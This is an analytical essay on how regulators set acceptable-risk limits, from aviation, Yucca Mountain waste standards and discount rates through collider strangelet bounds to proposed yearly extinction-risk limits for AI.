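### A limit that needs no view of the future

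The derivation uses an accident rate, the share of accidents due to systems, and a guess at the number of possible catastrophic failures. The regulators did not put a value on a life or weigh the benefits of flying against the deaths. They had no reason to choose a discount rate, since the passengers who bear the risk are alive now. Someone who holds the total view might count the victims' unborn descendants as part of the loss from a crash, but that would not change the result of the calculation.

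The regulators made a value judgment that the existing rate of accidents caused by systems was good enough for new aircraft. Passengers kept buying tickets, which is some evidence that they tolerated that rate, though they might have accepted a higher one or preferred to pay for a lower one. A limit per flight hour, like a limit per reactor, also allows total deaths to rise as the industry grows.

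This method starts by counting past accidents, so nobody could use it for extinction. The European think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in aviation, nuclear power, food and medicines. For an AI catastrophe, they have no comparable record to start from.

### Do people want AI to be as safe as flying?

An Australian survey suggests that the public wants aviation to be the safety standard for AI. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The figure comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, whose technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Neither article gives the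 question's wording or the answer options, so the 94% is hard to interpret. "As safe as aviation" could refer to the chance of dying on a flight, the number of deaths a year or the strictness of the regulation.

These readings give very different limits for extinction. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight and total deaths at about 150 a year. If AI were allowed to cause at most 150 expected deaths a year, the chance of an event that killed all eight billion people would have to stay below 1 in 53 million a year. The engineers' limit of one in a billion per hour, applied to an AI system that runs all year, would allow a chance of about 1 in 114,000 a year. The limit based on deaths is more than 400 times stricter, and a respondent could reasonably have had either limit in mind, or neither.

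Noetel also claims that experts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. For flying he gives the risk per flight, and for AI he gives forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million would give 600,000, so the figure of 4,000 must come from somewhere else. Noetel likens the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which suggests a comparison of expected deaths per year:

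150 × 4,000 = 600,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,640 a day, or five aircraft with some 330 people on each.

Comparing expected deaths is legitimate, but the result depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. Over the 74 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year come to about 44 million. A 2% chance of catastrophe produces that many expected deaths only if the catastrophe would kill about 2.2 billion people. If it killed 800 million, expected deaths would be about 1,400 times those from aviation, and if it killed everyone alive, about 14,000 times. None of these figures includes people who would have lived later. Counting the 100 trillion future lives used earlier to illustrate the break-even risk would raise the ratio to about 180 million.

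Among eight billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is a risk to each person of about 1 in 13,000 a year. A passenger would have to take six flights a day to face the same risk. If the forecasts are roughly right, the gap is very large on any of these calculations, though "4,000 times" is far too precise. The forecasts are judgments about something that has never happened, whereas the figure for flying comes from billions of passenger journeys.

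Other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile with a demand for airline safety. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years, but the other half either accepted that risk or were unsure, although it is 300,000 times the risk of death on a flight. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 44% expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not reject a 1% risk of catastrophe for these benefits. They may have answered two different questions, one about what they expect from a product and the other about a trade-off.

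Noetel also reports that 80% of people would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Because this is a preference between two options, it doesn't show that supporters found the remaining 0.5% risk tolerable.

Polls on AI can also differ widely on seemingly the same question. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), published in February, reports that 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The Lowy Institute, a think tank, found 64% in March and 65% in November, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026). Opinion probably didn't move 18 points within weeks, so the gap more likely comes from the wording or the choice of answers.

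A government can still learn from such surveys that many Australians would expect strong evidence of safety before a company released a dangerous system, and that many would give up years of progress for a large reduction in risk. But it can't get a probability from the answers, or learn much about why people want AI to be safe. A parent worried about their children and a longtermist worried about the next million years could both ask for AI to be as safe as flying.

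## Radioactive waste: a standard for the next million years

Limits for reactors and airliners mainly protect people who are alive when an accident happens. Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, so a regulator who allows its burial has to decide how much to protect people in the very distant future. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set radiation limits for a proposed repository under Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. Its 2008 standard was the first federal attempt to regulate public health up to a million years ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*.

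### From 10,000 years to a million

In 1992 Congress told EPA to write standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee reported in 1995 that some of the most important exposures might not occur for several hundred thousand years, long after the waste packages had begun to fail. It also judged the geology stable enough for useful calculations over about a million years. The committee therefore found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years and recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk. It declined to recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it considered that a question of public policy.

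EPA's 2001 rule nevertheless limited the dose only for the first 10,000 years, to 15 millirem a year. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural sources give the average American about 300 a year.) The Department of Energy, which was to build the repository, had to calculate and publish doses beyond that period, but no limit applied to them. EPA later explained in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) that its overriding reason for stopping at 10,000 years had been that the calculations became more uncertain further into the future.

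Nevada and several environmental groups sued. The D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it was inconsistent with the Academy's advice. The judges were applying the 1992 law and did not rule on what people owe to later generations. They also did not consider whether 15 millirem was strict enough, since nobody had challenged that figure. They remarked that this "might be a very different case" if EPA had started from the committee's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons. Some commenters urged EPA to act on this remark and defend the old cut-off with better arguments, but EPA chose to extend the standard to a million years.

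Congress had asked scientists for guidance, but they left it to the government to decide how much risk was acceptable. The court required EPA to follow their advice on timing, so EPA had to choose a dose limit for the remaining 990,000 years.

### The two dose limits

In 2005 EPA proposed to keep the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and allow 350 millirem after that. The higher figure was the estimated difference in natural radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, the community near the site, so even at the limit people in the valley would receive no more radiation in total than Coloradans already received from nature. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and many objected to using natural radiation as a measure of what an engineered facility may safely add. EPA dropped the comparison as a basis for the standard and set the later limit at 100 millirem.

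EPA's conversion factor, 5.75 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem (a rem is 1,000 millirem), gives the risk to a person who receives the full dose every year:

| Yearly dose | Period | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Risk from 70 years' doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 millirem | First 10,000 years | 1 in 116,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 100 millirem | 10,000 to 1 million years, final rule | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 250 |
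| 350 millirem | 10,000 to 1 million years, 2005 proposal | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 70 |

The early limit is close to the British benchmark for new nuclear stations, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The 2005 proposal would have allowed twice the risk that Britain tolerates from any large industrial plant.

EPA also changed how the Department of Energy had to show compliance. The department runs its model many times with different assumptions about factors such as corrosion and water flow, and each run gives a different dose. Under the 2005 proposal, the median result had to meet the later limit, whereas the final rule uses the mean. Suppose five equally likely runs give peak doses of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 1,000 millirem. The median is 20 and the mean is about 225. This repository would easily have passed the proposed test but would fail the final one, because the one very bad result raises the mean.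 Even if EPA had kept the figure of 350, switching to the mean could have made the standard much stricter.

### Why later people got a looser limit

EPA's main reason for the looser limit was again uncertainty. To measure this, it ran a simplified model of a repository that just met the 15 millirem limit in year 10,000 to the time of the highest dose. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentile dose estimates grew about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that over such periods the models could not reliably distinguish 15 millirem from a somewhat higher dose.

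Uncertainty alone doesn't show that the limit should be looser. If the true dose might be ten times the calculated one, a regulator could just as well tighten the limit, much as aviation regulators expect manufacturers to allow for uncertainty conservatively. EPA's partial answer was that its test was already quite cautious. The Department of Energy had to assume that someone would live where and when groundwater contamination was worst, and would use the water. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, told a Senate committee in 2006 that combining this assumption with a million-year period risked "excessive conservatism". He was speaking for himself, and saw a higher limit for the later period as one way to avoid this.

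EPA also argued that the waste packages would eventually fail, and that nobody should expect a repository to perform better afterwards than before. In EPA's view, burying waste had always implied that doses in the far future might exceed 15 millirem. This argument about what engineers can achieve bears on whether to build a repository at all, but later generations would not necessarily have reason to accept a limit just because builders can meet it.

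EPA chose 100 millirem because international bodies and many governments already used it as the limit on the yearly dose to a member of the public from man-made sources, apart from medical treatment. EPA could therefore say that people hundreds of thousands of years from now would get protection that regulators consider adequate today. Critics replied that the international limit covers all such sources together, and that regulators normally allow a single facility only part of it. EPA answered that the area had no other significant sources, and that it would not speculate about future ones.

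Other countries dealt with the same uncertainty differently. France applied a limit of 25 millirem for at least 10,000 years and kept the same figure afterwards, but only as a reference value. Sweden required a quantitative analysis for the first 1,000 years and, after that, an examination of various ways the site might develop. EPA kept its later limit binding but made it almost seven times looser, at 100 millirem. Whether that limit protects people better than an advisory 25 millirem depends on how regulators would treat a repository that exceeded the advisory figure.

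### What the present owes to later generations

The Academy's committee had described one principle of fairness, that later generations should face no greater risk than people would accept today. A single limit for all periods would follow that principle. But the committee called the choice between this principle and other versions of fairness "a matter for social judgment".

Opponents of the 2005 proposal wanted the single limit. Writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, Hauter (2005) argued in *Lax Radiation Standards for Yucca Mountain Nuclear Waste Repository* that if people today need a limit of 15 millirem, that limit should continue at least until the predicted peak. The anti-nuclear group NIRS calculated that 350 millirem a year would give 1 person in 72 a fatal cancer, and called the proposal a complete violation of fairness between generations.

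The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research made a different argument in its *Comments on the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency’s Proposed Rule for the Public* (2005). It objected to relaxing protection for people who would get no benefit from the power plants that produced the waste. Britain's nuclear regulator had likewise set a stricter limit for the public than for workers, because the public had no choice about the risk. People in the far future have no choice either, so by that reasoning their limit should be at least as strict as ours.

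One can reply that disposal benefits later people if the alternative is worse for them. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency argued in 1995 that burial meets our responsibilities better than surface stores, which later societies would have to guard and might neglect. A very strict limit that prevented burial and left the waste at the surface could put the people it was meant to protect in greater danger. This reply is weaker if a different site or better packages could meet that limit.

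Others thought that obligations might change further into the future. The Nuclear Energy Agency held that we become less able to meet them. The International Commission on Radiological Protection suggested that decision-makers could give less weight to doses in the distant future, but its reason was uncertainty. In earlier guidance, it had denied that allowing for uncertainty reduced the protection of later generations.

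EPA accepted that there is an obligation to future generations but found no consensus on its nature, how long it lasts, whether it changes over time or how to meet it. It left the general question open and decided only what it needed for the rule. It set the same limit for every generation in the first 10,000 years. For later generations, it chose a limit between the one its critics wanted and the one it had proposed, and justified it by uncertainty and present-day practice rather than by any claim that later people matter less. It described the two limits as offering "comparable, if not identical, protections" and warned against treating the rule as a precedent.

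The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the standard into its licensing rules with *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). The Department of Energy moved to withdraw its license application in 2010, before the commission had decided whether the repository met the limits.

### The same harm under a discount rate

American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House budget office. The 2003 version had agencies discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year. The 3% rate approximated the return on government bonds, and the 7% rate approximated the average pre-tax return on private capital. A 2023 revision cut the main rate to 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies may also add a calculation at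 a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

The present value of a benefit worth V that arrives in t years, at a discount rate r, is

V / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a safer waste package would prevent one death 500 years from now, and an analyst values that death at $14.2 million, the current American value of a statistical life. The present value depends enormously on the rate:

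| Discount rate | Present value of avoiding one death in 500 years | Present value of avoiding eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $98,000 | $785 trillion |
| 3% | $5.42 | $43 billion |
| 7% | 3 millionths of a cent | $231 |

At a 7% discount rate, it would not be worth spending $250 today to save eight billion people in 500 years. At 1%, the lowest rate in the table, eight billion deaths in 10,000 years have a present value of far less than a trillionth of a cent, so an analyst would find no reason to spend money on the years of peak dose. EPA's later limit comes much closer to treating present and future people equally. If making the limit 6.7 times looser after 10,000 years amounted to weighting later people's health 6.7 times less, the implied discount rate would be about 0.02% a year.

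The table holds the value of a death constant for 500 years, which exaggerates the effect of discounting if people become richer and will pay more for safety. Freeman and Groom recommend converting health benefits into money for each future year, and consider it an acceptable default to assume that the value of health grows about 2% a year. With that growth, the $5.42 at a 3% discount rate becomes about $108,000. But 2% growth for 500 years would make people some 20,000 times richer, and no one can forecast that with any confidence.

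Uncertainty about growth is also an argument for discount rates that fall over time. Suppose the right rate for the next 500 years is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Discounting at the average rate, 4%, gives the avoided death a present value of 4 cents. Averaging the present values at 1% and 7% instead gives about $49,000, nearly all of it from the 1% case. A single rate of about 1.1% would give the same result. The lowest plausible rate has more effect on the average the further ahead the benefit is, so the equivalent single rate falls over time.

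Britain adopted falling discount rates in 2003. HM Treasury's *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* describes a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, which declines after that. The rate reached 1% after 300 years. At those rates, the death avoided in 500 years has a present value of about $2,700, compared with 48 cents at a constant 3.5%.

The University of York reports that the government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part when it cut the headline rate to 3% in October 2026. Freeman and Groom had proposed 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. For longer periods, they wanted analysts to examine the effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound into very large errors in the result. They gave nuclear decommissioning as an example of a project too long for a standard set of rates.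 For pandemic preparedness and other projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, they proposed a starting rate of 1.5%, since help is worth more when society is poorer.

### Protection for whoever is there

EPA could do without a discount rate because it was not adding up benefits. Its limit applies to one hypothetical person, with habits typical of Amargosa Valley today, who is among the most exposed people near the site. As with the American objectives for reactors, the number of people exposed makes no difference to compliance. If 1,000 people each received 100 millirem a year from year 10,000 to year one million, about 57,000 of them and their successors would die of cancer. With ten people at the same dose, the figure would be about 570. (The real totals should be much lower, since most neighbors would get smaller doses and the peak would not last the whole period.)

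EPA's earlier general standards for nuclear waste limited total releases of radioactive material, with the stated goal of no more than 1,000 extra deaths worldwide over 10,000 years. The National Academies committee advised against a release limit for Yucca Mountain. It concluded that a limit for individuals would also protect the general public there, provided that people accept very low doses as a negligible risk. That condition matters because a tiny dose to billions of people could cause more deaths than a large dose to one village.

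Such a limit also avoids a puzzle about which people will exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a community that buries nuclear waste in a place where an earthquake releases it centuries later, killing thousands. The choice of energy policy affected who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were still worth living, it's hard to say that the policy made them worse off, and someone with a strict person-affecting view might find nothing wrong with it. EPA didn't have to resolve this, because its standard limits the dose to 100 millirem for whoever lives near the site.

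A regulator could apply that kind of protection to AI harms that leave people alive, by requiring that no later generation face a greater risk from a system than people accept today. But the protection applies only if there are people to protect. If humanity died out in year 5,000, the repository would meet the limit from then on, because nobody would be left to receive a dose. EPA assumed that people would live near Yucca Mountain for a million years, and had no reason to ask how bad it would be if they did not.

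A regulator could try to extend the principle by requiring that no generation face a higher yearly chance of extinction than the present one accepts. This would treat generations equally, but the regulator would still have to set that chance for the present generation, and the right figure depends on whether the future lives that extinction would prevent count as a loss.

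## Particle colliders: the first limits proposed for extinction

The rules for reactors, airliners and buried waste are written for accidents that humanity would survive. Physicists planning the first atomic bomb, and later a particle collider on Long Island, had to ask whether an experiment could end all human life. They and their critics proposed the first numerical limits on that risk.

### Compton's three in a million

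In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction. They gave no numerical probability, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way than their analysis allowed.

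In 1959, Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the atomic bomb project. According to the retelling in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of vaporizing the world was below three in a million. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly below that limit.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent wrote that he could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce Compton's figure. In 2000 he had asked Hans Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe, who had helped work out the theory at Los Alamos, thought the analysis supported no statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large" as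 an estimate of the risk.

The figure is still evidence of what Compton would tolerate, since he apparently never corrected the interview. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing this risk against the wartime Allied effort to build the bomb, and a limit set in those circumstances can't simply be applied to peacetime research.

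### The Brookhaven bounds

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dangers of colliders, traces the public alarm to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who was trying to calm it. In *Scientific American*, he replied to a letter about black holes and added that the collisions might conceivably produce "strangelets". He called a disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his comments set off a surge of media inquiries.

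A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If a collision made a long-lived strangelet with a negative charge, the strangelet might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it consumed the Earth.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Busza, Jaffe and colleagues explained that, to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, last long enough as tiny lumps, form in this kind of collision and tend to carry a negative charge. Experts considered each of these unlikely. To avoid relying on theory alone, the committee also noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

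Under one set of assumptions, if RHIC were to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 that survived on the Moon. Since the Moon still exists, they have presumably made no more than about one such strangelet there, which limits the risk from RHIC to about 1 in 10,000. Other assumptions gave limits of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5 billion. The committee wrote that the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error".

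The Moon argument had a loophole. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet would fly off at great speed and probably break up in further collisions. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet might emerge almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in newly forming stars and eventually blow them up. If such explosions added more than half to the known rate of supernovae, astronomers would have noticed. From this the three physicists calculated that a single RHIC collision had less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year for ten years, the total risk was below

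10 × 2×10^10 × 1/10^19 = 2×10^−8

or 2 in 100 million.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at the highest risk their evidence allowed, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, giving it a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven committee made the same mistake. It described the supernova result as 100 million times below the value needed for safety, but at that "safe" value RHIC would make about one dangerous strangelet in ten years.

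Kent criticized these statements, and the committee withdrew its claim that the bounds alone were reassuring. In its revised paper, the committee improved the bounds derived from the Moon about tenfold, to between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion over ten years. It no longer called any of them comfortable, and it said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the committee now also accepted that strangelets with particular unfortunate properties could invalidate all such bounds. The committee still held that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves.

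Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original paper.

These numbers are upper bounds, not estimates of the risk. Each is the highest risk that the evidence does not rule out, and the true risk may be far lower, or zero. The bounds from the Moon are also weaker than they look. In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that if the risk were exactly at the bound, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. A bound that held with 95% confidence would be three times as high.

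### From 120 deaths to 1 in 10^15

Kent then took up the question that the physicists had skipped, which was how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may proceed. He set the theoretical arguments aside and asked only whether the bounds would be good enough alone. About six billion people were alive, so a risk of 2 in 100 million meant

2×10^−8 × 6×10^9 = 120

expected deaths. The committee's weakest revised bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. No government, he argued, would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would draw the line somewhere below ten or so. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

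The multiplication needs some defense, because 120 certain deaths and a tiny chance of six billion are very different prospects. Kent defends it by appealing to risk aversion. People generally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. If the same goes for lives, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. Someone could reasonably disagree, since the gamble almost always leaves everyone alive, but they would have to explain why a community should worry less about losing everything than about losing a few of its members.

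To find a limit, Kent turned to British policy on the burial of radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm stay below 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed group of people, and that operators keep working to reduce it until it fell below 1 in a million. Such groups range from a few people to a few hundred. Kent took the policy to mean that a 1 in a million chance each year of killing about five people was the most that society would accept. That is 5 in a million expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills six billion people, the same average requires a yearly probability of

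(5 × 10^−6) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15

or 1 in a million billion. The supernova bound, spread over ten years, is two million times higher. Risk aversion would make the limit stricter still, but Kent had no way to say by how much, so he wrote only that the risk should be much less than 10^−15.

This calculation gives people who do not yet exist no weight. To include them, Kent supposed that ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, might inhabit the Earth for another billion years:

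10^10 × 10^9 / 100 = 10^17 lives

That is ten million times the present population in round numbers, so the limit becomes ten million times stricter, or 1 in 10^22 a year. (Bruce Tonn later derived another extremely small limit from duties to future generations.)

Kent's starting point is open to challenge. The board set the same limit on each person's risk whether the exposed group had five members or 300. Kent turned it into a limit on deaths by choosing a group of five. With 300, his method gives a limit of about 5 in 10^14, which is 60 times looser. Scaling up from Canvey Island, the industrial site that British nuclear regulators used as a benchmark for large accidents, gave a limit of 1 in 40 billion. This is about 25,000 times looser than Kent's, although both limits come from British policy on radiation hazards.

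Kent's step from present to future lives also has less official support than he suggests. He cites the board's rule that people living at any time in the future should get at least as much protection as people today. Like the American standard for Yucca Mountain, this rule protects whoever is alive at the time. It does not imply that the 10^17 future lives prevented by extinction are a loss. Kent concedes it is hard to say who would be harmed by their absence. He asks instead whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die and the planet to stay habitable. People who answer no have little reason to accept the stricter limit. Kent thinks policy should follow the majority's answer, which nobody knew when he wrote.

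### When the analysis may be wrong

A limit of 1 in 10^15 would be very hard for any safety case to meet, because the people who calculate the risk make mistakes. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

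P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The risk from a flawed argument alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

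A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

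The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, compared with a calculated risk of 2 in a billion a year. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in both this argument and the committee's argument from the Moon. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so our own survival is poor evidence that planets are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets form and calculated a risk below 1 in 10^12 a year, though that result also relies on a complex model.

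The weak point in the flawed-analysis argument is the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong. An error in the supernova paper would not make strangelets stable or give them a negative charge, so a physicist could fairly put this chance far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody has much idea what the chance is, and conclude that anyone who relies on a very low value should argue for it. Under Kent's limit, that argument would have to be extraordinary, because with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10^12.

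Using several independent arguments can reduce the chance of error. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. A 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva took roughly this approach. It gave reasons to expect that any microscopic black holes would evaporate, then reasons why those that did not evaporate could not shed their electric charge, and finally evidence from long-lived stars in case both arguments failed. The gain is smaller when the arguments share assumptions, as Kent had noted the theoretical and empirical cases for RHIC's safety did.

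On this reasoning, a regulator who adopted a limit as low as Kent's would in practice ban any activity with a plausible route to extinction, because no developer could produce good enough evidence. Activities with no such route, such as dropping a pencil, would still be allowed. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that, without a plausible mechanism, the world seems just as likely to end if you don't drop it, so the two risks cancel out.

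### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, argues that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the limit for extinction should be ten to 100 times stricter, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those ratios fit a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century.

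Russell's meltdown figure of 1 in ten million is a thousand times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His figure matches the British target for a large release of radioactivity, which also requires the containment to fail. If Russell had applied the same factors of ten and 100 to the core-damage benchmark, his limit would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

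Kent's method gives a very different answer from the same starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that a meltdown kills 1,000 people. At one in ten million a year, that is 1 in 10,000 expected deaths annually. To keep the average the same for eight billion deaths, the limit on extinction would have to be

(10^−7 × 1,000) / (8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−14

or roughly 1 in 10^14 a year. Russell's range is between 80,000 and 800,000 times looser, before anyone counts future people. It would be proportional only if a meltdown killed between 80 million and 800 million.

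Russell gave another reason in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that humanity would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year. This reason fits his numbers better. Kent quotes an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for an asteroid ten kilometers across, and Ord and colleagues give about one in a billion for large impacts. Some policymakers at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed such an "asteroid test" as a possible defense of the collider bounds.

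The asteroid test is attractive to a regulator because it compares one extinction risk with another, so the value of the future is the same on both sides and cancels out. But it relies on the natural risk being tolerable, and people never agreed to that risk and can't entirely avoid it. A new danger of the same size would double the total, and ten technologies that each just passed the test would raise it to eleven times the natural level. Kent did not dismiss the test, but he denied that it had anything close to a consensus behind it.

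The table converts the yearly limits into average deaths among eight billion people. Future people are counted only in the last row's limit.

| Yearly limit on extinction | Basis | Average deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser figure, about the asteroid risk | 80 a year |
| 1 in a billion | Russell's stricter figure | 8 a year |
| 1 in 40 billion | Canvey Island, scaled up | 1 in 5 years |
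| 1 in 10^14 | Russell's meltdown figure, scaled up | 1 in about 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10^15 | Kent, present people only | 1 in 125,000 years |
| 1 in 10^22 | Kent, with future lives | 1 in more than a trillion years |

Russell's looser figure and Kent's limit for present people differ by a factor of ten million, the same factor Kent added to account for a billion years of future lives. Two people who agree about the value of the future can therefore still propose limits ten million times apart if they start from different existing risks.

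For now, the choice hardly affects Russell's conclusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Even 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's wartime limit. The choice would start to matter if developers could show the risk was many thousands of times lower than these estimates.

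### Leaving out the benefits

A limit based only on expected deaths would forbid almost every activity. Kent's limit of 1 in 10^15 would allow an experiment to cause an average of one death every 125,000 years at today's population, and no bus company or hospital could operate under such a rule. People let buses run because they value the journeys more than they fear the accidents.

Kent accepted part of this objection. He did not think it affected his point about the 120 deaths, because anyone who refuses to let RHIC kill 120 people has already taken its benefits into account. But he conceded that weighing benefits might show 1 in 10^15 to be too strict, and his own guess about public opinion suggests that it would. If, as he guessed, people would tolerate up to ten deaths for the sake of RHIC, the tolerable risk of extinction is 1 in 600 million over the ten years, or about 1 in 6 billion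 a year. That is well over 100,000 times looser than the limit he took from radiation policy.

He was less persuaded by the objection that strict limits would halt progress. He thought further theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC a great deal if anyone had taken the problem seriously early enough. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before scientists proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in that experiment.

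In the break-even formula, benefits that last as long as the future can also offset the loss of future lives. Kent allowed that basic research has a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves or enables a great many lives. Suppose RHIC had a one in a million chance of producing knowledge that cut some other risk of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain would be 1 in 10^12 of the whole future, so the break-even risk would be about 1 in 10^12, however many people that future held. That risk is a billion times higher than 1 in 10^22 a year for ten years.

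AI could bring far larger benefits than a collider, so leaving benefits out matters more. At Russell's looser limit, a 1 in 100 million chance of extinction a year, AI would cause 80 expected deaths a year among people now alive, and a system that saved 100 lives a year would more than make up for them. If Kent's 10^17 future lives are also counted, the expected loss rises to a billion lives a year.

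## What follows if all future generations count in full

When Kent added the lives that extinction would prevent, his limit became ten million times stricter, but he left the public to decide whether those lives should count. Derek Parfit had argued in 1984 that those future lives are most of what is at stake. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

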